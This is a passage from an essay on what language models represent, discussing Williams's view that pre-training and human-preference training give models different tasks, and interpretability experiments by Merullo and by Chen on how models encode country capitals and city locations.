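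−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50.

A model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 and the false one 0.01 does worse:

−(0.8 × ln 0.99 + 0.2 × ln 0.01) ≈ 0.93.

Pre-training rewards a model for repeating people's mistakes as often as people make them. This supports Williams's conclusion that the task of a model that has only been pre-trained is to predict probable text.

Developers usually train chatbots further by having people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, often for being more helpful, honest and harmless. A second network learns to imitate these judgements, and the developers use its scores to adjust the model. Williams argues that during this training an answer's meaning helps determine whether the model gives similar answers in future. A model trained this way can have the task of getting things right about the world.

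Raters who haven't heard about Kraków will prefer "Warsaw", so their approval shapes the model directly, and truth does so only as far as they recognise it. A similar difficulty arises over whether the frog's snap is for food or for small moving things. The case for saying that truth shapes the model is stronger when a computer can check the answer, for example by running code the model has written, because the reward then depends on whether the code works and not on whether anyone believes it does.

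Williams looks for a system's task in its training, but the coin box example suggests that the task can also change afterwards. Suppose a company tests several models that have only been pre-trained and chooses one for a geography service because its answers are the most accurate. By Dennett's rule, that model now has the job of answering correctly, although nobody has altered it. Shea also allows people to give an existing system a new function by using it in a new way. This won't satisfy someone who wants meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but the company's choice does provide a standard by which "Warsaw" is a mistake.

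We can't tell what a model represents from its task alone. Even a model that only predicts text might do so by representing the world. For instance, to imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it could first represent the right capital and then choose a plausible wrong one. Alternatively, it could rely on facts about which names tend to occur together.

We need to know which internal relations a model uses. Williams describes experiments by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found that a model changed "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular set of numbers to its activations. When they added the same numbers while the model was processing "China", it tended to produce "Beijing". The model therefore seems to use a general relation between countries and capitals, although the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

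Such a relation could still be one between words. Williams suggests testing this with cases where common associations differ from the facts. For example, people often associate Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, though neither city is the capital. Researchers would adjust the model's internal states to match the real capitals more closely, then to match the common associations instead, and see which change improved its performance more. For a model with only pre-training, better performance would mean predicting text better, even when the text was false. If matching the real capitals helped more even by this measure, that would be good evidence that the model predicts text by keeping track of the world.

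The closest experiment so far is from 2023, when Yida Chen and colleagues tested two models trained only to predict text. When a sentence mentioned a city, they pushed the model's activations away from those that matched the city's real latitude and longitude. The models then became worse at identifying which country the city was in. But Chen and colleagues measured success by true answers, which by Williams's reasoning is the wrong standard for these models. They also didn't test the effect of disturbing word associations instead, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models relied on an internal map of where cities are or on the way people write about them.
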